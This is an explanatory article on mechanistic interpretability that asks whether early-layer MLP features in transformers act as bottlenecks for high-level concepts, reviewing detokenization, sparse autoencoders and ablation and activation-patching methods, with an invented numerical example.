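# Early-layer MLP features as bottlenecks for high-level concepts in transformers

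## What is an early-layer MLP feature, and what can it see?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what these networks compute. Some report that a few units in the first MLP layers carry a concept that later layers depend on, so that removing the units removes the concept. Such units would be a bottleneck for the concept. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what information reaches an early MLP.

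### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts text into items from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens. It might split the sentence "Anna feeds the penguins" into five tokens: "Anna", "feeds", "the", "pengu" and "ins". The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding, which is 4,096 numbers long in Meta's open model Llama 2-7B. Each position then has one running vector, the residual stream. Every attention layer and every MLP layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Layers don't overwrite the stream, but a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one.

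At the last position, the stream starts as the embedding of "ins", which is of little use by itself because the same token might end "ruins" or "cabins". Attention can bring over information from "pengu", and an MLP can then respond to the two together. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a token's raw score for coming next, before the scores are converted into probabilities.

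The MLP takes the stream vector $x$ at one position and returns

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$, $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (The formula leaves out bias terms.) Each term of the sum is one neuron. Half of the neuron is a detector: the dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points along $k_i$, and $\sigma$ of that number is the neuron's activation. The other half is the vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The input sets the amount of $v_i$ and cannot change $v_i$ itself. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply each activation by a second number computed from the same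 input, so that a neuron has two detectors and still only one vector to write.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) called $k_i$ the key and $v_i$ the value, and these names are still used. Each layer of the model studied in the paper had 4,096 neurons, four times the width of its residual stream, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. An MLP's output is therefore normally a blend of hundreds of value vectors, so anyone who claims that one of them carries a concept should also explain what the others are doing.

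### What reaches an early MLP

"Early" has no official boundary, but a fair reading is roughly the first quarter of the layers, such as the first eight of 32 in Llama 2-7B or the first three of 12 in GPT-2 Small.

The first MLP receives only the current token, its position, and whatever one round of attention has added. In some models it receives even less. The Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, and Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that this makes the first MLP a function of the current token alone. Its whole behaviour could be written as a table with one row per vocabulary item. No neuron in that layer can separate two meanings of a token, because the MLP receives no information from the surrounding tokens.

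In models such as GPT-2, where attention comes before the MLP in each layer, the MLP also receives weighted sums of vectors from earlier positions. In the first layer, each of those vectors still represents a single token, unaffected by its neighbours. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) showed that first-layer neurons can still detect broad properties of the preceding text. Six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention broadly over that text and depend only weakly on its content. Gibson approximated their joint effect on a neuron as a sum in which every earlier token raises or lowers the neuron's input by a roughly fixed amount that shrinks with distance. The entire vocabulary can then be ranked by this effect, with "the" as the current token. For neuron 704, "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise the input while "color", "mom"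 and "GOP" lower it, so the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Other neurons in the same layer detect religious text, astronomy or computer code. The approximation closely tracked the heads' true contributions over 1,000 web texts (median correlation 0.95), but underestimated them on the Bible, which uses words like "the" and "of" unusually often.

So a neuron in the first layer can respond to what most readers would call a high-level property of the text, but it does this by counting words, and word counts don't show who did what to whom. Gibson's detailed analysis covers only one small model. It excludes models with rotary position encodings, such as Llama, because their attention is much harder to split into position and content.

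MLP features in deeper layers can draw on more context. In the second layer, attention gathers vectors that already include the first layer's output, so a single step can bring in information the first layer has combined. Attention also reaches further back in later layers. Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the five preceding tokens is higher in early layers than in later ones.

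Researchers can follow this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits, built nonwords by shuffling the pieces, and tested whether a probe could tell the two apart from the vector at the last piece. In the first couple of layers of Llama 2-7B, the probe did barely better than chance. The groups separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% in layer 13. Accuracy at the second-to-last piece was only 61%, which suggests that the probe detects the completed word and not just pieces that often occur together. A bottleneck claim also needs evidence that the model uses this information, and a probe can only show that the information is present.

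### Neurons, groups of neurons and SAE latents

A feature is a unit of analysis that researchers claim represents something. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is an actual part of the model, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own combination of neurons and few features are active at once.

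If so, a group of neurons may be the better unit. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) collect the MLP activations for many tokens in a matrix $A$ and factor it as $A \approx ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons that tend to fire together, and the non-negative matrix $Y$ gives the strength of each group at each token. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the vector that the group writes to the residual stream. Their features for the days of the week share a core of neurons and differ in a few that are specific to each day, so removing the core would affect every day. Their features matched concepts comparatively well in the first layers of Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small. They suspect that fewer concepts are entangled in these layers because there have been fewer rounds of attention.

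The most common choice is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an activation vector $x$ becomes

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and $W_e$, $b$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are parameters of the autoencoder. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large total strength, which pushes most $f_i$ to zero. Their model had 512 neurons; they concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents and went as high as 131,072.

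An SAE latent is part of a description of the model and does not map neatly onto the model's components. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that interpretable features of this kind typically combine extremely many neurons. An SAE trained on MLP activations or MLP outputs describes that MLP, while one trained on the residual stream describes the sum of everything below it, including attention and embeddings, so its latents are early features but not strictly MLP features. It is also unsettled whether training this extra network is worthwhile, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) indicates.

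### What counts as a high-level concept

People who write about early features use "high-level concept" for different things. Sometimes they use it for the meaning of a word, such as that "pengu" and "ins" together name a bird, or that "die" is an article in German and a verb in English. An early MLP could plausibly have all the information it needs to identify such a meaning, since the evidence is in the token itself or within a few positions of it.

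Sometimes "high-level concept" means the identity of a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. The name often spans several tokens, may be shared by several entities, and is useful to the model mainly because it leads to facts that aren't in the text. Detecting the name is different from having access to those facts.

Sometimes they mean an abstract property of a passage, such as whether a request is harmful. No single token determines this. A request for help with poisoning somebody and a leaflet on treating poisoning share much of their vocabulary, so a tally of the sort Gibson found in GPT-2 Small would be similar for both. An early bottleneck for harmfulness would be much more surprising than one for "penguin", and evidence for a "penguin" bottleneck does little to support the existence of one for harmfulness.

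### Shallow patterns and detokenization

The idea that MLP layers specialise by depth goes back to Geva and colleagues. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for recurring patterns in the prefixes and labelled each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (such as a recurring topic). Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to prefixes that were all about television shows but shared no wording. An automated test on 1,600 neurons was consistent with these labels, since deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation less in the upper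 layers than in the lower ones.

This is good evidence for a trend but fairly weak evidence about any given early neuron. A single annotator judged each neuron, using only its strongest activations, and the "lower" region covers more than half of the model. The vocabulary had about 270,000 items, enough to hold most words whole, so the model rarely had to assemble words from pieces. That assembly seems to be a large part of what early layers do in other models.

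Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named that job in *Softmax Linear Units*. They proposed that early neurons "de-tokenize", meaning that they map the tokenizer's artificial units to more natural ones. One neuron fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others fired on "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and ignored the English word. Such neurons are hard to classify as either shallow or semantic, because each is tied to one token but also depends on the context. Elhage and colleagues called the picture very preliminary. They had found these neurons in models with a modified activation function that encourages features to line up with single neurons, after making almost no progress with early MLPs in ordinary models. They later added a warning that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its general behaviour, which also applies to the annotations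 of Geva and colleagues.

Later work has kept the broad ordering. Lad and colleagues propose four stages for several model families, with detokenization first, though they stress that the stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream after an intermediate layer to see which next token the model would favour if it stopped there. It shows very little progress towards a prediction in the first half of the network. Geva and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in individual neurons. In layers 1 to 10, the token that a neuron's value vector most favoured almost never matched the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. Output tokens are therefore a poor guide to what early neurons write, which is one reason researchers use interventions instead.

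Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. In Llama 2-7B, they locate the main step in the second layer (Layer 1, counting from zero). Attention carries a weak signal from the earlier piece of a word to its last piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. They found attention and the MLP playing the same roles in twelve models, within the first 6–30% of the layers.

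They also reject the idea that the MLP looks up stored words like dictionary entries. When they multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 4, its resemblance to the vector of the unsplit word rose until the factor reached 1 and then declined, with no sudden step. This result doesn't seem to justify rejecting the idea. The scaling acts after the neurons have fired, so the resemblance would presumably rise smoothly even if a single neuron had retrieved the vector.

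Busigin and Pinter tested only words that the tokenizer holds as single tokens, splitting them artificially so that they could use the unsplit word as a reference. Rare words, technical terms and many proper names have no single token to compare with, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism assembles these words.

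## What would make a feature a bottleneck, and how does ablation test it?

No MLP feature in an ordinary transformer is a bottleneck by design. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so after $L$ layers the stream at one position is

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

where $z^0$ is the token's embedding, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in layer $l$. The embedding is still a term of this sum at the end, and every layer on the way can read it. If an early neuron that detects "penguin" stopped firing, later layers would still have "pengu" and "ins" to work from. Perhaps they never learned to put the two together, in which case the neuron really is a bottleneck, but only an experiment on the particular model can show that.

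Engineers can also build a bottleneck into a model. A concept bottleneck model computes a list of concept variables from its internal vectors, then makes its prediction only from those variables. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) add such variables to pretrained transformers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The transformers' layers still pass full vectors to one another, so the bottleneck applies only to the final prediction. To check that the prediction relies on particular variables, they ablate the ones that most support it and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number at random.

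### What the word requires

A feature is necessary for a concept if removing the feature removes the concept's influence on the output. It is sufficient if adding the feature to a run that lacks the concept makes the model behave as if the concept were present. It is specific if removing it leaves other concepts intact. It has no substitute if nothing else in the model carries the same information in parallel or can rebuild it after the feature is removed.

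A bottleneck needs all four, at least to a large degree. To see why, suppose a concept affects the output only through one feature, and take two texts that differ only in that concept. Replacing the feature's value in either run with its value from the other should then switch the model's behaviour too, because no other difference between the texts reaches the output. If this works in only one direction, the concept also affects the output by a route that bypasses the feature.

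A component can be necessary without being a bottleneck, as a toy circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer detects the two together and raises the logit of "Prize". Removing the head's output breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. But patching the head's output into a run on two random words does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" reaches the neuron by another route and is still missing. The neuron is the only bottleneck because it is the only component that is both necessary and sufficient.

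Redundancy gives the opposite result. If either of two features is enough for the behaviour, supplying one restores it and removing only one changes nothing. Removing both would break it, so a set of features can be a bottleneck even when none of its members is. Joint effects can also exceed the sum of the separate ones. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once, and the peak effect on factual recall was 1.75 times the sum of the layers' individual effects. Such a result describes the whole set and is only weak evidence about any one layer in it.

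A substitute will normally make the necessity test fail, so it may seem odd to list it separately. The trouble is that a small effect of removal has two explanations: either the feature does little, or it does a great deal and something else took over when it went. (The second does happen, and language models partly repair themselves after some ablations.)

Without specificity, the bottleneck claim is trivial. For example, the entire residual stream after layer 5 is necessary and sufficient for everything the model does afterwards, and has no substitute. Whole MLP layers have a milder version of the same problem. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so if a concept disappears when that MLP is ablated, this is weak evidence that the concept is located there.

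Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how far this problem extends. They used six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, and five models. For each task they found the components that mattered most on at least half of the examples, set those components to zero, and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and composition:

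$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without task set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Then they calculated how much more performance on a task dropped when they removed that task's own components than when they removed another task's. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points when the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but 29.4 points when they were individual neurons. A second method of picking the components gave differences of 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. In Llama 3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLP layers. So it makes sense to look for a bottleneck by ablating neurons or small groups of them rather than an entire early MLP.

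The important neurons varied between examples of the same task. Only about 4% of those in a typical example recurred in at least half of the task's examples. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2-2B were only slightly more consistent. A bottleneck for "penguin" has to be the same feature across penguin texts, and these results suggest that such consistency isn't the norm. But a task like answering science questions covers many concepts, so the important neurons for a single concept could well be more consistent.

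### Decodable or used

After the first MLP, the residual stream contains both the MLP's output and the original embedding, so a probe that identifies "penguin" there could be relying on either. Even if the information were only in the MLP's output, later layers might not use it, so we need an intervention to show that the model's answer depends on it.

It also matters what one measures after the ablation. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, averaged the residual-stream vectors for sentences that express a concept and for matched sentences that don't, and took the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, ablating this direction reduced the separation between the groups by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for a random direction. Henry calls the direction causal, but the experiment measured the separation between internal vectors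 and doesn't show whether the model's answers changed. The random baseline is also very easy to beat, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with the concept's direction (Henry acknowledges that 0.07% is about what chance would give). No single layer accounted for the whole effect, which counts against a bottleneck at any one layer.

Testing whether a model uses a feature requires a text in which the feature's concept changes what the model does. For example, one could measure how much higher the logit of "fish" is than that of "hay" after "Anna feeds the penguins some".

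### Ways to remove a feature

Let $f(x)$ be a feature's activation on a text $x$, and let $v$ be the vector it writes to the residual stream. An intervention replaces $f(x)$ with another number $a$, so the feature adds $a\,v$ to the stream and the rest of the model runs from there. The main methods differ in how they choose $a$ and in which later components receive the changed value.

| Intervention | Replacement for $f(x)$ | What the change in output measures |
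|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | the cost of the feature writing nothing |
| Mean ablation | average of $f(x')$ over a set of texts $D$ | the cost of the feature no longer varying with the text |
| Resample ablation | $f(x')$ for a random text $x'$ from $D$ | the cost of the feature having a value that belongs to some other text |
| Negative ablation | $\alpha f(x)$ with $\alpha < 0$ | how far the feature can push the output the other way |
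| Activation patching | $f(x')$ for a chosen counterpart $x'$ | how much of the difference between two texts the feature carries |
| Path ablation | any of these, but only where one later component reads the feature | how much of the effect takes that route |

A neuron's usual activation may be well away from zero, so setting it to zero may not be a good way to represent a concept's absence. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a neuron fires at 5.0 on nearly all text and at 5.2 on penguins. Later layers may rely on the constant 5.0 for reasons unrelated to penguins, so zeroing the neuron could do a lot of damage that has little to do with the concept. For this reason, *Thinking Sparks!*, which applied zero ablation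 to attention heads, treats a large effect only as evidence that a head is necessary under complete removal.

How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ran both ablations on the units most involved in grammatical agreement and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five model families, including Llama and Mistral, where average activations were close to zero. It was 0.541 in GPT-2, which many of the classic ablation experiments used and where the averages were often far from zero.

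Resampling has the advantage of giving the feature a value it really takes on some text, but the result depends on which text one draws. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, patched in activations from 15 other prompts and relied on the average because the effect varied substantially between prompts.

All of these replacements can do damage of two kinds, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the text. Spoofing occurs when the new value adds false information, so that the model treats the text as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. Only deletion is evidence that the model needed the feature's information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm:

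$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the discrepancy between them. No replacement chosen independently of the text can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because the expected loss from drawing a value at random is an average of the losses for individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

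Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should name John. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant caused only 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. So most of the loss that the usual methods measured on this task came from using an unsuitable value. But the best constant can also hide a feature. If every test text is about penguins, a constant that signals "penguin" does no harm. The mean has the same problem when $D$ contains only penguin texts.

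*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses negative ablation on neurons that it proposes as access points to what a model knows about a named entity. It multiplies a neuron's activation by $\alpha$, going as low as $-3$, and describes the outcome as a test of necessity, with other entities as controls. "Necessity" seems the wrong word. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 silences the neuron, but a negative $\alpha$ adds a vector that opposes its normal contribution. A ReLU neuron never produces such a vector by itself, because its activation can't be negative. A strong effect at negative $\alpha$ shows that the neuron can strongly influence the output, but the model might still perform well when the neuron is silent.

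### Patching and paths

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts and three runs. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the model first runs on the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", and then on the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied over from the clean run. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

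$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising and use it to test sufficiency. *PatchLens* (2026) adds a sensible qualification: the activation is sufficient in the context of the corrupted prompt, which already supplies the rest of the sentence. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising, and tests necessity.

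The pair of prompts determines which concept is tested. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find a component that distinguishes the two people but will miss one that responds to political leaders in general, because its activation is the same in both runs. Likewise, swapping "penguins" for "parrots" tests for the particular bird, and testing for a "bird" feature would require a second prompt that doesn't mention a bird.

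Some studies corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and they recommend swapping words wherever possible. The choice of method is especially important for claims about early MLPs because these layers receive the noisy embeddings almost directly.

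Patching a feature affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, $g_0$ and $g_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input, the network computes

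$$g_1\big(g_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + g_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The term $x_0$ goes straight to the output, as an embedding does in a transformer. $x_1$ passes through the first layer only, $x_2$ through the second only, and $x_3$ through both. In the intact network, all four are the same input. Replacing only $x_3$ with a different input removes the first layer's influence on the second but keeps the first layer's direct contribution to the output.

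An earlier version of the method, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), introduced the related idea of freezing, which means holding a component at its clean-run value while something before it changes. That study froze the attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, so a head's direct effect included whatever later MLPs did with its output. For an early MLP feature, this choice could determine the result, because the feature may affect the prediction mostly through later MLPs.

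### One feature, four percentages

The following numbers are invented. Let the score be the model's preference for "fish" over "hay" after "Anna feeds the penguins some", and suppose that it is a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = e + f + b$$

The embedding contributes $e = 1$ by a route that bypasses the early feature, and the feature contributes $f = 3$. A later backup contributes $b = 2 - f$, limited to between 0 and 2. In the clean run, $b$ is 0 because $2 - 3$ is negative, so the score is $1 + 3 + 0 = 4$.

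| Intervention | $f$ | $b$ | Score | Share the feature appears to carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 4 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| Mean ablation (mean of 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Multiplication by −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Zero ablation with $b$ frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |

Zero ablation removes 3 points and the backup restores 2. The resulting 25% is the right figure for the effect of deleting the feature from the model, for instance to make it forget about penguins, although deleting the feature would be a poor way to do that.

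Mean ablation lowers $f$ by 2 and the backup restores 1. The 25% loss here comes from the feature no longer distinguishing this text from an average one. It matches the loss under zero ablation only because the backup exactly offsets any change in $f$ between 0 and 2. It also depends on the reference texts. For example, the mean would be 1 if a third of them had $f = 3$ and the rest had $f = 0$. Resampling from those texts would leave the score at 4 a third of the time and at 3 otherwise, for an average loss of about 17%.

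Multiplying the feature by −1 has too large an effect for the backup to offset, because the backup can't go above 2. Of the 4 points lost, 1 comes from removing the feature and 3 come from the feature now pushing towards "hay". The 100% drop shows that reversing this feature is enough to cancel the preference. It isn't really the feature's share of the preference, because the drop has no upper limit. Multiplying by −2 would bring the score to −3, a drop of 175%.

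Freezing the backup shows that in the clean run, 3 of the 4 points come directly from the feature and none from the backup. McGrath and colleagues call this change of −3 the direct effect, and the change of −1 under ordinary zero ablation the total effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect, which here is +2, the amount the backup added. Path ablation can also isolate the effect through the backup. If only the backup receives $f = 0$ and the feature still contributes its 3 points directly, the score rises from 4 to 6.

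The feature is not a bottleneck, because three quarters of the preference remains when it is ablated. Freezing the backup is the right way to show that the feature is the main contributor in normal use, but a bottleneck claim must also hold when the rest of the model can respond to the ablation. The reversal alone would wrongly suggest that the feature is a perfect bottleneck.

Patching gives different results depending on the direction. Suppose that in a matched text without penguins, $e$, $f$ and $b$ are all 0, since the backup has no penguin information to use. Copying $f = 3$ into that run raises the score from 0 to 3, which is 75% of the difference between the texts. Copying $f = 0$ into the penguin run lowers the score only from 4 to 3. The feature is therefore largely sufficient for the score but mostly unnecessary, as expected when a backup can compensate for it.

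The percentages also depend on using a logit difference as the score. If "fish" and "hay" were the only possible answers, the probability of "fish" would be 98% in the clean run, 95% after zero or mean ablation, 73% with the backup frozen and 50% after the reversal. Accuracy would not change until the reversal, which produces a tie. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this sort of reason. Components contribute roughly linearly to logits, whereas the same change in logit difference can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also warn that a logit difference can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell, which may happen when a patch simply damages the model, so checking the two logits separately is worthwhile.

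## How much of a concept is already in the token?

The token "pengu" rarely occurs outside "penguin" and its variants, so its embedding could carry much of what a model associates with penguins before any layer has run. If a neuron in the first MLP fires on "pengu" and writes a "penguin" vector, it may only be converting the embedding into a form that later layers can use more easily. In that case, ablating the neuron would show that the model's output depends on the token's identity, which is true of nearly every language model task.

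### The first MLP as an extension of the embedding

The suspicion that the first MLP does little more than this comes from work on GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* mostly studies attention heads, but it also knocks out the MLP layers one at a time on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives a gift. The model still did well when any one MLP was knocked out, unless it was the first. It failed when all the later MLPs were knocked out together, so they matter jointly.

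The first MLP contributes almost nothing directly to the answer. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that reruns part of the study, splits the model's preference for the right name into each layer's contribution at the last position, and practically all of it comes from attention layers. So the first MLP must matter because of what it supplies to later layers, presumably at the names themselves. When the original study tested whether certain heads copy names, it already used the residual stream at each name after the first MLP as the heads' input, rather than the bare embedding. With that input, the three main heads ranked the right name among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time.

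In informal notes on GPT-2 Small, Neel Nanda proposed that the first MLP is in effect part of the embedding. On this view the first attention layer does little, and the stream after the first layer is approximately

$$z^1 \approx e_t + T(t)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current token $t$ and $T(t)$ is an MLP output that depends only on $t$. Later layers then identify the token mostly from $T(t)$.

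Nanda guesses that GPT-2 needs a second embedding because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If no layer did anything, the logit of token $t$ after token $s$ would be $e_s \cdot e_t$ (ignoring normalisation), which is the same if $s$ and $t$ are swapped. "San" would then raise the logit of "Francisco" exactly as much as "Francisco" raises the logit of "San", even though "San Francisco" is far more common in English than "Francisco San". Adding the MLP's output $T(s)$ changes the logit to $(e_s + T(s)) \cdot e_t$, which can differ between the two orders.

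This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't fully explain why the first MLP would break the symmetry, since any later layer could also do so. Perhaps an early correction is more useful because every later layer can read it. If the conjecture is right, the first MLP should matter less in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Writing the layer as a lookup table

To test the broader view, one can run every vocabulary item through the model alone and store the first MLP's outputs in a table. In practice each token follows a marker for the start of the text, because models treat the first position oddly. (TransformerLens adds the marker for this reason even though GPT-2 never saw it there in training.) The next step is to run ordinary text and compare the MLP's real output $m$ at each position with the table's row for the current token. The share of the variation that the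 table reproduces is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - T(t)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \bar m\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average output over all positions. The best possible table would store $\bar m_t$, the average of the real outputs for token $t$. Any other table has a larger error, and the error splits neatly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - T(t)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \bar m_t\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar m_t - T(t)\rVert^2$$

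The first term is the effect of context, which no table can capture. The second is the error added by recording the token in isolation. A table of isolated tokens therefore gives a lower bound on how much of the layer's output the token determines.

In the Pythia models, the first MLP receives only the current token, so the table is exact. It can't be exact in GPT-2 Small, because Gibson's neuron separates British from American English even when the current token is "the", and the table has only one row for "the". $R^2$ could still be high, since one neuron among 3,072 adds little to the total variation.

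A more informative test would be to replace the MLP with the table during a run and see which behaviours get worse. The same test works for a single neuron if we fix it at its usual value for the current token, instead of at zero or its overall average. If the concept is still present, the neuron was supplying information about the token, and the context added nothing that mattered.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, made a related measurement on the whole residual stream rather than the first MLP. For 38,000 prompts, they compared the vector at the last token with the vectors of vocabulary items run through the model alone. The vectors pointed in very similar directions at every layer of every model tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors within a layer often share a large common component that makes any two of them look similar.

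Their second result avoids this problem. The closest vocabulary item was the prompt's own last token or a trivial variant of it more than 20% of the time, compared with practically zero by chance. This held in late layers and for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. But the residual stream always contains the original embedding, so the measurement can't separate what the first MLP adds from what was there before it.

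### What damage to the first MLP can show

If the first MLP is an extended embedding, that explains why ablating it harms nearly every task and why this harm is weak evidence about any one concept. Zeroing the MLP removes $T(t)$, which later layers normally use to identify the token, at every position. This affects "Anna" and "feeds" as well as "penguins", and it harms every task that depends on reading the input.

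Mean ablation doesn't help much. *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced a component's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. For a layer that encodes tokens, this average still encodes that a name is present but not which one, so the model can't choose between Mary and John.

Activation patching has a similar weakness. The paired prompts in the TransformerLens notebook differ in only one token, the giver's name. An MLP that only re-encodes tokens would carry that full difference at that position, so patching it would have a large effect even if it had computed nothing about giving or receiving.

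### Sparse autoencoders with a lookup table

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that many SAE latents are, in effect, rows of such a table. A few tokens and short phrases are far more common in training text than the rest. Since a token's activation in context resembles its activation alone, devoting latents to common tokens reduces reconstruction error efficiently. Consistent with this, the public SAEs they examined for GPT-2 Small's residual stream reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The first 21 latents for layer 8 include one for "Pier", one for "told" and one for "recipe" and "recipes".

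Their remedy is to give the SAE the table outright. The reconstruction of an activation $x$ at token $t$ becomes

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

where $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is a vector stored for each token. They initialise it with half of the token's activation in isolation and then train it with the rest of the SAE. The formula for $f_i(x)$ doesn't change, so a latent can still respond to the token, but it gains less by doing so because the table already supplies that part of the reconstruction.

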